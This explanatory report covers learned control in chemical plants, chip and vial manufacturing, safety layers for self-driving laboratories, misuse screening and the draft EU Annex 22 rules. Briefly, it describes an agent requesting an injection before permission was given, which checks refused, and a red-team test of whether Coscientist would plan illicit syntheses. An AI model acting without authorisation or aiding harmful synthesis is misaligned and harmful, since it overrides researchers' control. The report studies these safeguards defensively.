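Most process control relies on feedback, which means comparing a measurement with its target and acting on the difference. The standard method is the PID controller, which dates from 1922. It sets a valve or heater according to

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

where e is the current error and the three K values are constants that engineers tune. The first term responds to the size of the error. The second grows for as long as an error persists, so it corrects a steady leak that the first would only partly offset. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. A PID controller normally moves one valve to correct one measurement, and it struggles when several disturbances arrive at once.

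Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how the measurements would respond to a series of future adjustments. It finds the series that best meets the targets within the permitted limits, makes only the first adjustment, then measures again and recalculates. This repeated correction lets it tolerate a somewhat inaccurate model. In *Smart control, real impact* (2025), Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues estimate that advanced process control, the family of methods that includes model predictive control, takes seven to eight months to set up, partly because engineers have to disturb the plant deliberately to fit the model. (They work for Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and its subsidiary KBC, which sell an alternative.)

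That alternative is reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called a reward after each one. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state of the plant.

The program learns whichever policy scores highest on the reward, so a poorly chosen reward can produce a poor policy. Suppose the reward is −e² − ws, where e is the error in a tank's level in per cent, s is the steam used in tonnes per hour, and w is a weight set by engineers. Policy A has an error of 1% and uses 10 tonnes of steam per hour, while policy B has an error of 4% and uses 7. If w is 1, A scores −11 and B scores −23, so the program learns A. If w is 6, A scores −61 and B scores −58, so it learns B. An alarm set at a 5% error would not go off under either policy, even if a 4% error made the product less pure.

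### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a working chemical plant is at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when JSR's synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Waste heat from other parts of the plant warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. Rain or snow can suddenly upset this balance. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), reports that the plant had already tried model predictive control and rule-based automation without success, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

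Yokogawa's FKDPP program controlled the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), preparation began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train FKDPP's control policy. They then checked the policy against live data and past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. Experienced operators also judged whether its instructions were sensible.

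Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators entered the program's suggested valve settings themselves before the program controlled the valves directly. This was a good precaution because it tested the program on the real plant while a person still had to approve each action.

In the same account, plant staff say the current policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they hope to reach 2%. The plant's existing interlocks and other independent safety systems stayed in place, and staff could switch the program off and return to normal operation if it went wrong. But in normal operation an experienced person had adjusted these two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on operators who still know how to do that.

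Staff said they had no worries about the trial, but one of them recalled several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the program because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. An unfamiliar action may be an improvement or a fault, and an operator who watches only the valves can't easily tell which. The level and the product quality stayed acceptable during the trial, which was better evidence of whether the program was working well than how familiar its moves looked.

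### What has happened since

After a maintenance shutdown, the program resumed control of the column for most of the following year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that control remained stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. By July 2026, Chai claimed three years of full operation.

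Yokogawa has also installed the method at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP programs jointly control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reported that the plant initially used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the new version of CENTUM, its plant control system, would go on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard.

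| Claim | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FKDPP learns stable control in about 30 rounds | Simulation | Company report |
| It ran two valves for 35 days | Live production | Company report with dates and method, but no count of interventions |
| It cut steam use by 40% | Live production | Companies' comparison with earlier manual control |
| It ran for three years with no model changes | Live production | Company slides, which conflict with another company account |
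| It cut amine and steam use by 10% to 15% at Fadhili | Live production | Initial company figures, with the evaluation still under way |

None of these figures comes from an independent measurement. The long run at Yokkaichi is still substantial evidence that the controller ran, since a plant that sells its product has little reason to keep a controller that repeatedly disrupts production. The evidence on interventions is vaguer. Yokogawa states that "basically, no human intervention was required" during the 35 days, which could mean there were a few.

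Donepudi and colleagues report that 100% of batches met their specifications but don't say how many there were. If the plant had tested one batch a day for 35 days and all had passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. It would also help to know the failure rate under manual control, because operators may have produced very few bad batches themselves.

The 40% saving is large enough that some of it is probably real. It applies only to the steam the plant had used to maintain the column's level. A comparison with earlier operation can also mix the program's effect with changes in weather, output or available waste heat. The plant could isolate the program's effect by switching between the program and manual control in randomly chosen weeks. Published successes also give a biased picture of industry. Chai cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy BCG in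 which 68% of manufacturers had started using AI but only 16% had met their targets for it.

The accounts differ on whether the same program stayed in use after changes to the plant. According to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the same model remained in use after modifications during a routine shutdown, and Chai reports zero model changes. But *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown, and used data from the trial. These may have been different shutdowns. In the slide, Chai also attributes the success to the model having "learned new process dynamics", which is hard to reconcile with no change to the model.

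A model that learns during operation can develop faults after it is tested, whereas a test of a static model remains valid because the model's parameters stay fixed. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as "constantly learning", but their procedure trains it in simulation and then installs it. In this newer procedure, software builds the simulator from two years of the plant's records. This is quicker than working from design data, but the simulator may not separate the effects of the valves from the operators' habits.

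### Correcting the next wafer

Chip factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of steps. The machines drift as residue builds up inside them and parts wear. Factories usually can't measure the film or groove a step produces until the step is over, so they adjust the recipe between wafers instead of during the process, which is called run-to-run control.

Suppose a machine should deposit a film 100 nanometres thick and normally adds 2 nanometres a second, so the recipe calls for 50 seconds. The controller keeps an estimate of the machine's offset, which is how much thicker or thinner than expected the film comes out. After each measurement it calculates

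new offset = old offset + λ(measured thickness − 100)

next deposition time = (100 − new offset)/2

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the machine suddenly starts making films 4 nanometres too thin and λ is 0.5, the film on the first affected wafer measures 96 nanometres. The offset becomes −2 and the next deposition lasts 51 seconds, which produces a film of 98 nanometres. The one after that measures 99 nanometres, and the error keeps halving with each wafer.

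A steady drift is harder to remove. If the film gets 0.2 nanometres thinner with every wafer, the controller always lags behind, and the error settles at 0.2/λ, or 0.4 nanometres. A higher λ would reduce this lag but make the controller more sensitive to bad readings. If the machine is working perfectly but one measurement comes out 10 nanometres too high, a controller with λ at 0.5 makes the next film 5 nanometres too thin. Lowering λ to 0.2 reduces that error to 2 nanometres but slows the correction of real changes. After the sudden 4-nanometre shift, the film thickness would still be 1.3 nanometres out after five corrections.

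A false reading misdirects the search in a laboratory, while in a factory it leads to a recipe change that makes a working machine produce bad films. Engineers therefore often reject implausible readings or remeasure the wafer before changing the recipe.

### Predicting measurements that nobody took

Measuring every wafer would slow production, so a factory may measure only one in 25. Virtual metrology uses a model to predict the thickness of the other 24 from the machine's sensor readings, such as gas flow, pressure and temperature. Engineers train the model on measured wafers. The run-to-run controller can then respond after every wafer, usually with a lower λ for predictions than for measurements.

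The model's weakness is that it relies entirely on those sensors. If a flow meter starts to read high, the machine lets in less gas than the recipe calls for, and the films come out thin. The recorded flow and predicted thickness both stay on target, so nothing in the machine's data would show the fault. The next physical measurement could reveal it, but by then the machine may have processed up to 24 wafers, or more if the measured wafer has to wait in a queue.

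A factory can make better use of its measurements by choosing wafers for which the model's estimated uncertainty is high. It should still measure some wafers at random, because a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, as happens with overconfident surrogate models in laboratories. Chip makers treat detailed yield figures as trade secrets, so outsiders can rarely check how much any of this improves production.

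### Inspecting 100,000 vials

Makers of injectable medicines inspect every vial for particles, cracks and badly fitted stoppers. A typical machine spins the vial, stops it abruptly and photographs the liquid while it is still moving. Particles change position between images, which distinguishes them from scratches on the glass. But air bubbles also move, so machines that follow hand-written rules tend to reject many good vials. A neural network can learn to tell bubbles from particles if it has enough labelled images of both.

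Real defects are scarce. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, a manufacturer has to inspect about a million to collect 1,000 examples. It can make defective vials on purpose, but these may look different from those the production line makes by accident. Another approach is to train a model only on good vials and have it flag anything unusual, much as AEGIS does with images of pipette tips. Such a model can find defects that nobody anticipated, but it may also flag harmless changes such as a new label or a different reflection.

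Consider a batch of 100,000 vials, of which 0.1% are defective. The machine catches 98% of the defective vials and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Good | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,097 | 98,903 | 100,000 |

Only about 9% of the rejected vials are defective, because good vials are so common that the 1% rejected by mistake far outnumber the defective ones. The machine still does its main job well, since it cuts the number of defective vials in the batch from 100 to two.

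The manufacturer may want people to re-examine the rejected vials and recover the 999 good ones. If these inspectors wrongly release 10% of the defective rejects, about ten defective vials return to the batch, five times as many as the machine missed. Re-examination could therefore save money but lower the batch's quality.

Now suppose a lamp dims and the machine catches only 90% of defects. Ten defective vials pass instead of two, but the number of rejects falls only from 1,097 to 1,089. That number would typically vary by about 33 between batches by chance, so nobody would notice the drop. Checking a random sample of accepted vials hardly helps, because a perfect inspector who examined 1,000 of them would have only about a 10% chance of finding a defect.

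The practical solution is to run known defective vials through the machine at regular intervals. If each run uses 100 vials, a fall in detection from 98% to 90% raises the expected number of misses from two to ten. To show with 95% confidence that the machine catches at least 98%, the manufacturer would need to test 149 different defective vials without a miss. That result would apply only to the mix of defects in the test set, since a machine that finds every crooked stopper may still miss tiny glass fragments.

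### Living cells and printed metal

Most automation in bioprocess development is still at levels 1 and 2 on the autonomy scale, according to Helleckes and colleagues. They expect production to combine models and advanced control with human oversight, because cultures behave differently in larger vessels. In a large tank, for example, cells may get less oxygen in some places than in others. A recipe that outperforms others in a small vessel can therefore do worse than them in a large one. This happened on a smaller scale when OpenAI and Ginkgo moved their protein reactions from plates to tubes.

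They propose public tests that compare results for the same cells and conditions in laboratory and pilot-scale equipment, which would show how often a model's predictions remain accurate at the larger scale. Helleckes and colleagues consider it unclear how often AI tools that design experiments, write protocols and troubleshoot automated processes fail in a production system, and how much oversight they need.

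Cell therapies made from a patient's own cells pose a different statistical problem because each batch treats one person. The starting cells differ every time, and a failed batch may leave a very ill patient without treatment. If a model controls when the cells are fed and harvested, and the first 50 batches all succeed, the failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. A manufacturer with few patients might need years to estimate the rate more precisely.

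In metal 3D printing, a laser melts powder one layer at a time, and cameras can record the light from the molten metal. A learned model can use these recordings to flag layers that probably contain pores. Its accuracy per layer can be misleading because errors accumulate over many layers, as they do over a robot's steps. If a part has 5,000 layers and the model raises a false alarm on 0.1% of sound layers, over 99% of perfect parts will trigger at least one alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. Manufacturers using the model to accept or reject parts therefore need error rates for whole parts, checked by a separate method such as X-ray scanning. Error rates measured on small test pieces may not apply to larger parts, which heat and cool differently.

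### How models decay, and how staff can notice

A model can be accurate when installed and become less accurate later, even if nobody alters it. A new supplier's powder may flow differently, or a pump may wear, which changes the process so that the same settings give a different product. A replacement camera may record the same vial in slightly different colours. This changes only the model's input, so adjusting the process in response would make good product worse.

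Feedback can hide such changes. As deposits build up in a heat exchanger, a controller opens the steam valve a little further each week to keep the temperature on target. The product looks normal until the valve is fully open, after which the controller can no longer compensate and the temperature falls. Engineers should therefore track how large the controller's corrections are as well as whether it meets its targets.

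The most direct way to check a predictive model is to compare its predictions with later measurements. Suppose a virtual metrology model's errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre, and a worn part makes its predictions 1 nanometre too high. An alarm that responds only when a single error exceeds 3 nanometres would take 44 measurements on average to go off. If the factory measures one wafer in 25, that is 1,100 wafers. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small errors in the same direction, typically needs about ten measurements, or 250 wafers, with a similar rate of false alarms.

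Software can also flag sensor readings or images unlike those in the training data, without waiting for a measurement of the product. Helleckes and colleagues recommend showing operators these alerts along with the model's uncertainty, and requiring a person to check whenever measurements leave their expected range. These alerts would miss the faulty flow meter, whose readings look normal, so a plant also needs to recalibrate its sensors against references that the model doesn't use.

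Retraining can restore a decayed model, but it needs labels from an independent source. If an inspection system learns from vials it accepted, each missed defect becomes an example of a good vial, and the next version is more likely to miss the same defect. Before relying on the new version, staff can run it alongside the old one without letting it control anything and examine the cases where the two disagree. A medicine maker may also have to validate the new version before using it. A plant that keeps the old version can return to it if the new one performs badly, as ENEOS Materials' staff plan to do at Yokkaichi, but this works only if the old version still suits the plant's current conditions.

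## How are accidents and misuse prevented?

When a learned program took over control of two valves at Yokkaichi, the plant's interlocks and other independent safety systems stayed in place. Those systems protect a single process with known hazards. A self-driving laboratory needs similar protection, but it may use different chemicals every week, and its software is designed to propose conditions that nobody has tried.

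### Physical hazards

In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases heat even faster. If the mixture can't lose heat as fast as it produces it, the temperature climbs until the reactants run out or the vessel fails. A failed vessel can release toxic vapour or start a fire.

Robots add their own hazards, because an arm can hit a person or knock over a bottle. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile laboratory robots, warns that laser scanners and force sensors don't detect small hazards such as spills, dropped vials and contaminated gloves. A robot may therefore drive through a spill. Its lithium-ion battery can also explode in a fire.

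Working with small volumes limits many chemical accidents. A one-litre vessel holds 1,000 times as much as a one-millilitre vial of the same shape but has only 100 times the surface, so each millilitre in the vial loses heat about ten times as easily. There is also less to burn or inhale. If a millilitre of toluene evaporated in a closed room of 50 cubic metres, the air would contain about 5 parts per million, while a litre would produce about 4,600, which is dangerous to breathe. But a laboratory that runs unattended for days may store litres of solvent beside its reaction vials, and some gases are dangerous even in small amounts.

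Using small volumes protects much less against the escape of an organism than against a chemical spill. A tenth as much toluene produces a tenth of the vapour, but bacteria that divide every 20 minutes make up for a tenfold smaller release in about 66 minutes if they find somewhere to grow.

### One dangerous command

Suppose a laboratory heats water-based mixtures in sealed glass vessels that burst at 10 bar. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from several Chinese institutions, gives 80% of the burst pressure as an example of a pressure limit, which would be 8 bar here. A vessel sealed at room temperature and half full of water reaches about 8 bar at 160°C and nearly 12 bar at 180°C. A language model's plan includes a 180°C step copied from a published procedure, but that procedure used a steel vessel.

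The laboratory first checks each command against a list of permitted materials and settings. In *PUDA* (2026), software that connects AI agents to laboratory equipment, an agent can choose a named command and its settings but can't rewrite the reviewed code that moves the hardware. This stops the agent from bypassing a limit in that code. But a heater limit of 250°C still allows a request for 180°C, which can be dangerous for some liquids in some vessels. The laboratory therefore also needs limits on combinations of temperature, liquid and vessel.

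Pre-run checks can apply such a limit. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, software checks the settings, the order of the steps and the limits of each device. It then consults a central record of the laboratory's current state, for example to confirm that the heater is free and calibrated. The check will still pass if the record lists a steel vessel but a technician has loaded a glass one. Möller and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a technician to certify the robot's setup before any chemistry starts. The technician must do this at the robot's own computer, so a remote agent can't.

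The next step is simulation in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory. Safe-SDL would simulate the whole path to the requested state, because a process can exceed a limit on the way to a safe endpoint. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a similar simulation that enforces limits on container volume and stirring speed and rejects hazardous chemical combinations. But if the simulation takes the vessel's type from the incorrect record, it will model a steel vessel and predict that it can withstand 12 bar.

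Run-time monitoring uses measurements from the experiment itself. Safe-SDL proposes a control barrier function, a rule that restricts commands more tightly as the system approaches a limit. For a limit of 160°C, the rule could be

maximum heating rate = 0.1 × (160 − T)

where T is the temperature in °C and the rate is in degrees per minute. The rule allows 6 degrees per minute at 100°C, 1 degree per minute at 150°C and none at 160°C. If the planner asks for 5 degrees per minute, the controller leaves the command alone until 110°C, then slows the heating. The mathematical guarantee requires accurate measurements and enough control over the temperature. If the reaction releases more heat than the cooling system can remove, no permitted command will keep the temperature below the limit. The rule also needs the right limit, so an incorrect vessel record can defeat it too.

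An interlock can act without that record. A pressure switch wired to the heater's power supply could cut the power at 8 bar, regardless of the software's commands. The cutoff pressure has to be safe for the weakest vessel that fits the heater. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* notes that devices differ in where they enforce safety. Many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, but some other instruments only raise an alarm and rely on the laboratory's software to respond. Engineers need to know which kind each device is before connecting it to an agent.

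Containment limits the harm if pressure in a vessel keeps rising. A relief valve or rupture disc opens under the pressure itself, without power or software. It must be large enough to release the pressure in time and must vent somewhere safe. A shield and a fume hood protect people if the vessel still breaks. In a biology laboratory, filters and lower air pressure inside the room than outside help keep organisms from escaping.

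A person or an automatic system can trigger an emergency stop, which cuts power to the heater. The vessel stays hot and pressurised for a while, so nobody should open it immediately.

### Why the last barrier must not depend on the planner

Suppose the pre-run check, the simulation and the run-time monitor each miss 10% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous commands get past all three. But if 5% of dangerous commands involve an incorrect vessel record that defeats every check, about 5.1% get through. A fourth check that uses the same record would hardly help. A relief valve that fails to open one time in 100 would reduce the share that causes harm to about 0.05%, because its failures don't depend on the record.

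Safe-SDL says that no single failure can cause physical harm without passing several independent layers of protection. That is true only if the layers don't rely on the same information. If the monitor relies on the planning model for what the vessel is made of, one mistake can make both fail. The last barrier should therefore have a limit that the planner can't set or change, its own sensor or mechanical trigger, and a way to act without the laboratory's main software.

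Some processes also change too fast for people or most software to react to. Flash Joule heating, a method of making materials with a burst of electric current, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Safe-SDL recommends limiting the energy available, so that even a complete control failure can't release more than the equipment can withstand.

### When stopping is dangerous

A chemical reaction can continue after the robot running it stops. Adding an ingredient slowly limits how much heat the reaction can still release. Suppose a reaction would heat its mixture by 200°C if no heat escaped. If a pump adds one ingredient slowly and only 10% of it is unreacted when the pump stops, the remaining reaction can raise the temperature by at most 20°C. If the robot adds it all at once and cooling then fails, the temperature can rise by the full 200°C. An emergency stop that cuts all power also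 stops the cooling, so it could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The safe response is usually to stop the heater and the feed but keep the cooling and stirring on. In a biology laboratory, the fans that hold air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms should probably keep running too.

Engineers need to define a safe state for each step in advance. The framework in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* would do this by listing a recovery action for each device, such as returning a heater to a safe temperature. It would also mark physically irreversible operations, and could require a higher level of approval for them or forbid automatic retries.

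*UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for laboratories, keeps interlocks on local computers so that they still work if the internet connection is lost. Those computers also continue queued tasks, which avoids abandoning a reaction halfway but may leave a remote supervisor unable to stop it. The auditable-laboratory framework would instead block further actions and start a safe response if a regular "still running" signal disappeared. Which approach is safer depends on the reaction.

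Labs also need rules for restarting after a failure. Möller and colleagues store the number of consecutive failures permanently, so that restarting the server doesn't clear the count and let a faulty robot back into service. Safe-SDL would require someone to acknowledge an aborted operation and find the cause before trying again.

### What has run on real equipment

Safe-SDL reports no hardware tests of its own. In its best example, a planner issued a command to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would reach 300°C, so the safety software rejected the command, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Safe-SDL calls this a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or say when it happened.

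Safe-SDL also presents UniLabOS as a working example of its principles, including a procedure called CRUTD, but the two use that name for different procedures. Safe-SDL's CRUTD (create, read, undergo, test, do) simulates and tests an operation before executing it. UniLabOS's CRUTD (create, read, update, transfer, delete) keeps digital records consistent with the movement of materials. UniLabOS's use of CRUTD is therefore not evidence that Safe-SDL's procedure works, although UniLabOS can also check for collisions in simulation.

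The Experiment-as-Code team at the University of Michigan ran its software in a real battery laboratory. The software coordinated a pump, a valve and an instrument that measured how well six lithium sulphate solutions conducted electricity. The results agreed with earlier studies, which is good evidence that the software could run a normal experiment. The team doesn't report testing the software with a fault or an unsafe command, so the experiment doesn't show how well the safety checks work.

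*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, from October 2026, is more explicit about what remains to be done. Its basic control and logging software exists, but its safety gate is only a proposal and its hardware safety statistics are pending. The gate would continuously check temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware, including while a reaction is waiting. It would not check pressure, so in the example above it would help only if someone had set the correct temperature limit for the vessel. Under the proposal, pressure, chemical and biological hazards outside the gate's rules need separate controls and human approval. The paper shares an author with Safe-SDL, so the two aren't independent support for the approach.

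The best hardware evidence for permission checks comes from *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study that connected an agent to an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. A researcher first approves the method, the samples and the maximum number of injections, and separately gives the agent permission to act. Several programs then check each request. In the first 52 minutes, they refused 12 requests, including one to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission. Later, the agent submitted 13 samples over almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. The refusals show that the checks can block an agent on a real instrument, although an unauthorised injection is far less dangerous than an overheated vessel.

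| Proposal | Main safeguards | What exists or has run | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe-SDL* | Operating limits, simulation, real-time control of commands | No hardware tests of its own | The framework as a whole |
| *Experiment-as-Code Labs* | Checks of code and equipment state; rules for pausing, aborting and recovering | One real conductivity experiment | Response to faults and unsafe commands |
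| *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* | Safety gate, continuous monitoring, linked event records | Basic control and logging software | Safety gate on hardware |
| Liu and colleagues | Approved limits, permission to act, checks of each request | One real measurement campaign | Protection against serious physical hazards |

Safe-SDL would give a laboratory more autonomy after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. That is too few to rule out severe accidents. After 300 such operations, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or one incident a day in a laboratory that performs 100 operations daily. Engineers also need to create faults, in simulation or under controlled conditions, and measure how many the safeguards stop.

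### Accident records

Safe-SDL lists four kinds of incident in automated laboratories: reactions that overwhelmed the cooling system under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from protocol that compromised biological containment. It gives no laboratory, date or source for any of them, so outsiders can't verify or count them.

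It also describes an automated synthesis that produced a by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. The result was mainly a failed experiment, but the same error could send the wrong substance into a hazardous reaction.

There appears to be no public incident reporting system specifically for self-driving laboratories. Safe-SDL calls for an international one, similar to those in aviation and nuclear power, with anonymous reports that protect commercial secrets. Some accidents may enter ordinary workplace records, but those records may not show that software chose the experiment. Scientific papers are a poor substitute because, as Tobias and Wahab note, they rarely discuss laboratory safety. A-Lab's published log is unusually informative, but it classifies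 faults as mechanical or communication problems, not by whether they could have hurt someone.

The lack of confirmed accidents is weak evidence of safety, because nobody knows what share of accidents becomes public or how many hours these laboratories operate. Suppose 50 laboratories operate for two years and no accident becomes public. If every accident would have become public, the true rate is probably below 3 accidents per 100 laboratories per year. If only one accident in ten becomes public, the rate could be as high as 30 per 100.

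Near misses would provide more data because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes linking the records of what command was proposed, what the safety check decided and what the machine did. Investigators could then tell whether the software blocked a bad plan or a machine carried out a good plan badly. The current software only adds to its log in normal use, but someone with full access could alter the log, so the paper calls for storage that reveals tampering.

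### Screening for misuse

Relief valves and interlocks can limit both accidents and deliberate damage to equipment. But they might not stop someone from making a harmful substance, because every step could be safe for the laboratory itself. Preventing this requires checking who is requesting the work and what it would produce.

Cloud laboratories can verify a customer's identity and organisation, restrict the materials and procedures the customer may use, and have staff review unusual requests. According to Safe-SDL, Emerald Cloud Lab authenticates users, encrypts communications and compares commands with authorised experiments. The developers of Coscientist, the GPT-4 chemistry agent, tested whether it would plan the synthesis of illicit compounds. According to Tobias and Wahab, the developers concluded that it made malicious experiments easier for people without training, and that fully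 monitored cloud laboratories were safer than machines merely connected to the internet. Tobias and Wahab also expect commercial cloud laboratories to guard against misuse because their survival depends on it. This incentive is a good reason to expect screening, but it doesn't show how well the screening works.

Software can also check materials. ChemCrow, another early chemistry agent, compares requests with lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors before it plans an experiment. Safe-SDL would enforce a list of permitted materials outside the language model, so that manipulating the model would not remove the restriction. A list of permitted materials is stricter than a list of banned ones because it excludes anything nobody has assessed. But a laboratory that searches for new compounds can't list all its products in advance, so people still have to assess what the permitted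 ingredients might produce.

DNA suppliers that screen orders generally verify the customer and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. An expert reviews any worrying match, because legitimate researchers also order such sequences to develop vaccines and tests. If one order in 100,000 is malicious and the software flags 1% of legitimate orders, reviewers will see about 1,000 legitimate orders for each malicious one, even if the software catches every malicious order.

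Screening also has gaps. Standards differ between suppliers and countries, databases can't include dangers nobody has recognised, and a reviewer may know little about how the customer will use the product. A laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA does, needs its own screening because no outside supplier sees the sequence.

Approval protects against misuse only if nobody can secretly change the experiment afterwards. Tobias and Wahab recommend that a responsible person approve every plan and all its code, and that the system then prevent changes to either. This can be hard in practice. At the Toronto laboratory, about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval process. The change was harmless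 and the researcher had asked for it, but an intruder with the same access could also have raised the limit.

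## What do regulators require?

The Toronto researcher went through only the laboratory's own approval process to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. A medicine manufacturer that changed a production setting in the same way could be breaking the law.

### Research and production

Research laboratories mainly have to follow general safety law. An employer must assess hazards and protect staff, whether a chemist or a program chose the experiment. In the US, the laboratory safety standard requires a written plan that identifies which operations need the employer's approval in advance. The standard predates self-driving laboratories, so each laboratory has to work out who gives that approval when software proposes an unfamiliar reaction overnight. Other rules cover pathogens, genetically modified organisms and controlled drugs. These rules protect people and the environment, but they don't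 require a laboratory to show that its optimiser chooses experiments well or that its conclusions are right.

Medicine manufacturers must validate each production process by collecting documented evidence that the process consistently makes acceptable product. They must also have a change control procedure, in which staff describe a proposed change, assess its effects, decide what to test and approve the change before anyone uses it.

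The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in January 2025 that can apply to some of a robot's work but not the rest. According to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the guidance covers models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, efficacy or quality, including in manufacturing, but it doesn't cover drug discovery. A model that picks a promising molecule is therefore outside its scope, but the guidance applies if the company later submits a model's output as evidence that the molecule is safe.

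### Which models the draft Annex 22 allows

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines covers computerised systems, and a proposed Annex 22 would add requirements for systems that contain AI. The European Commission published the draft in July 2025 with PIC/S, an international network of medicine inspectorates. PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to models that learned from data and have "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

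| Type of model | What it does | Draft rule for critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | Keeps its parameters fixed and gives the same output for the same input | Allowed after testing |
| Dynamic | Keeps learning automatically during use | Excluded |
| Probabilistic | May give different outputs for the same input | Excluded |
| Generative AI, including language models | Produces text or other content | Excluded |

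A manufacturer can still update a static model by retraining it separately, testing the new version and installing it. A deterministic model can also be inaccurate or uncertain. One that always gives a particular vial an 80% chance of being cracked is deterministic, even if the vial is sound. The neural network in A-Lab that switched off connections at random would probably not count as deterministic. The draft excludes language models by name from critical work, even if a manufacturer sets one up to give repeatable answers. For non-critical work, it allows them if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

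Before testing starts, an expert on the process has to approve a description of what the model will do and which inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria, under which the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company that wants to replace human inspectors therefore has to measure how many defects those inspectors miss, which it may never have done.

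The draft also calls for a record of which features led to each decision during testing. For a vial inspection model, this could be a heat map that shows whether the model reacted to a crack or to a reflection beside it. When the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it label the result "undecided".

Change control applies to the model and also to physical changes, such as a new label on the vials or a new lamp above them. The manufacturer has to justify any decision not to retest.

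### Keeping the test data separate

A model can score well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones, so the draft requires controls to keep test data out of development. A company that splits one pool of data must do so before training, restrict access to the test portion, and log who opens or changes it. Developers should never have had access to the test data. A small company that can't keep its staff apart may let someone who has seen the test data work on training, but only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

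Training and test data can overlap accidentally. Suppose a company photographs 500 vials ten times each, then randomly assigns 80% of the photographs to training and the rest to testing. About 89% of the vials will have photographs in both sets, so the model may recognise a particular vial's scratches instead of learning what defects look like. The draft therefore requires that physical objects in the final test were not also used in training, unless the features in question are independent.

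The company must also record how many times it has used the test data. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company tries ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, assuming independent results.

These concerns predate the arguments about language models. In 2021 Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector, published *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications*, a list of questions for companies using static models. He asked for evidence that no test data had already been used to train or tune the same algorithm. He later became rapporteur of the group drafting Annex 22.

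### When a person makes the decision

The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less if the model only advises an operator. The manufacturer must then define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review or test every output.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published by Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026, gives an example of what such a review can miss. The consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked plausible. Comparing months of results showed that one site had never received a "high" rating, though some of its deviations should have. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile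 products, and it associated words such as "sterile" with serious problems. The site did packaging, so its reports lacked those words. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Reviewing outputs one at a time would not have solved this, because the evidence was in the overall pattern. The draft's requirement to check that inputs still match the intended use is closer to what the company needed.

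### Has the EU adopted a final text?

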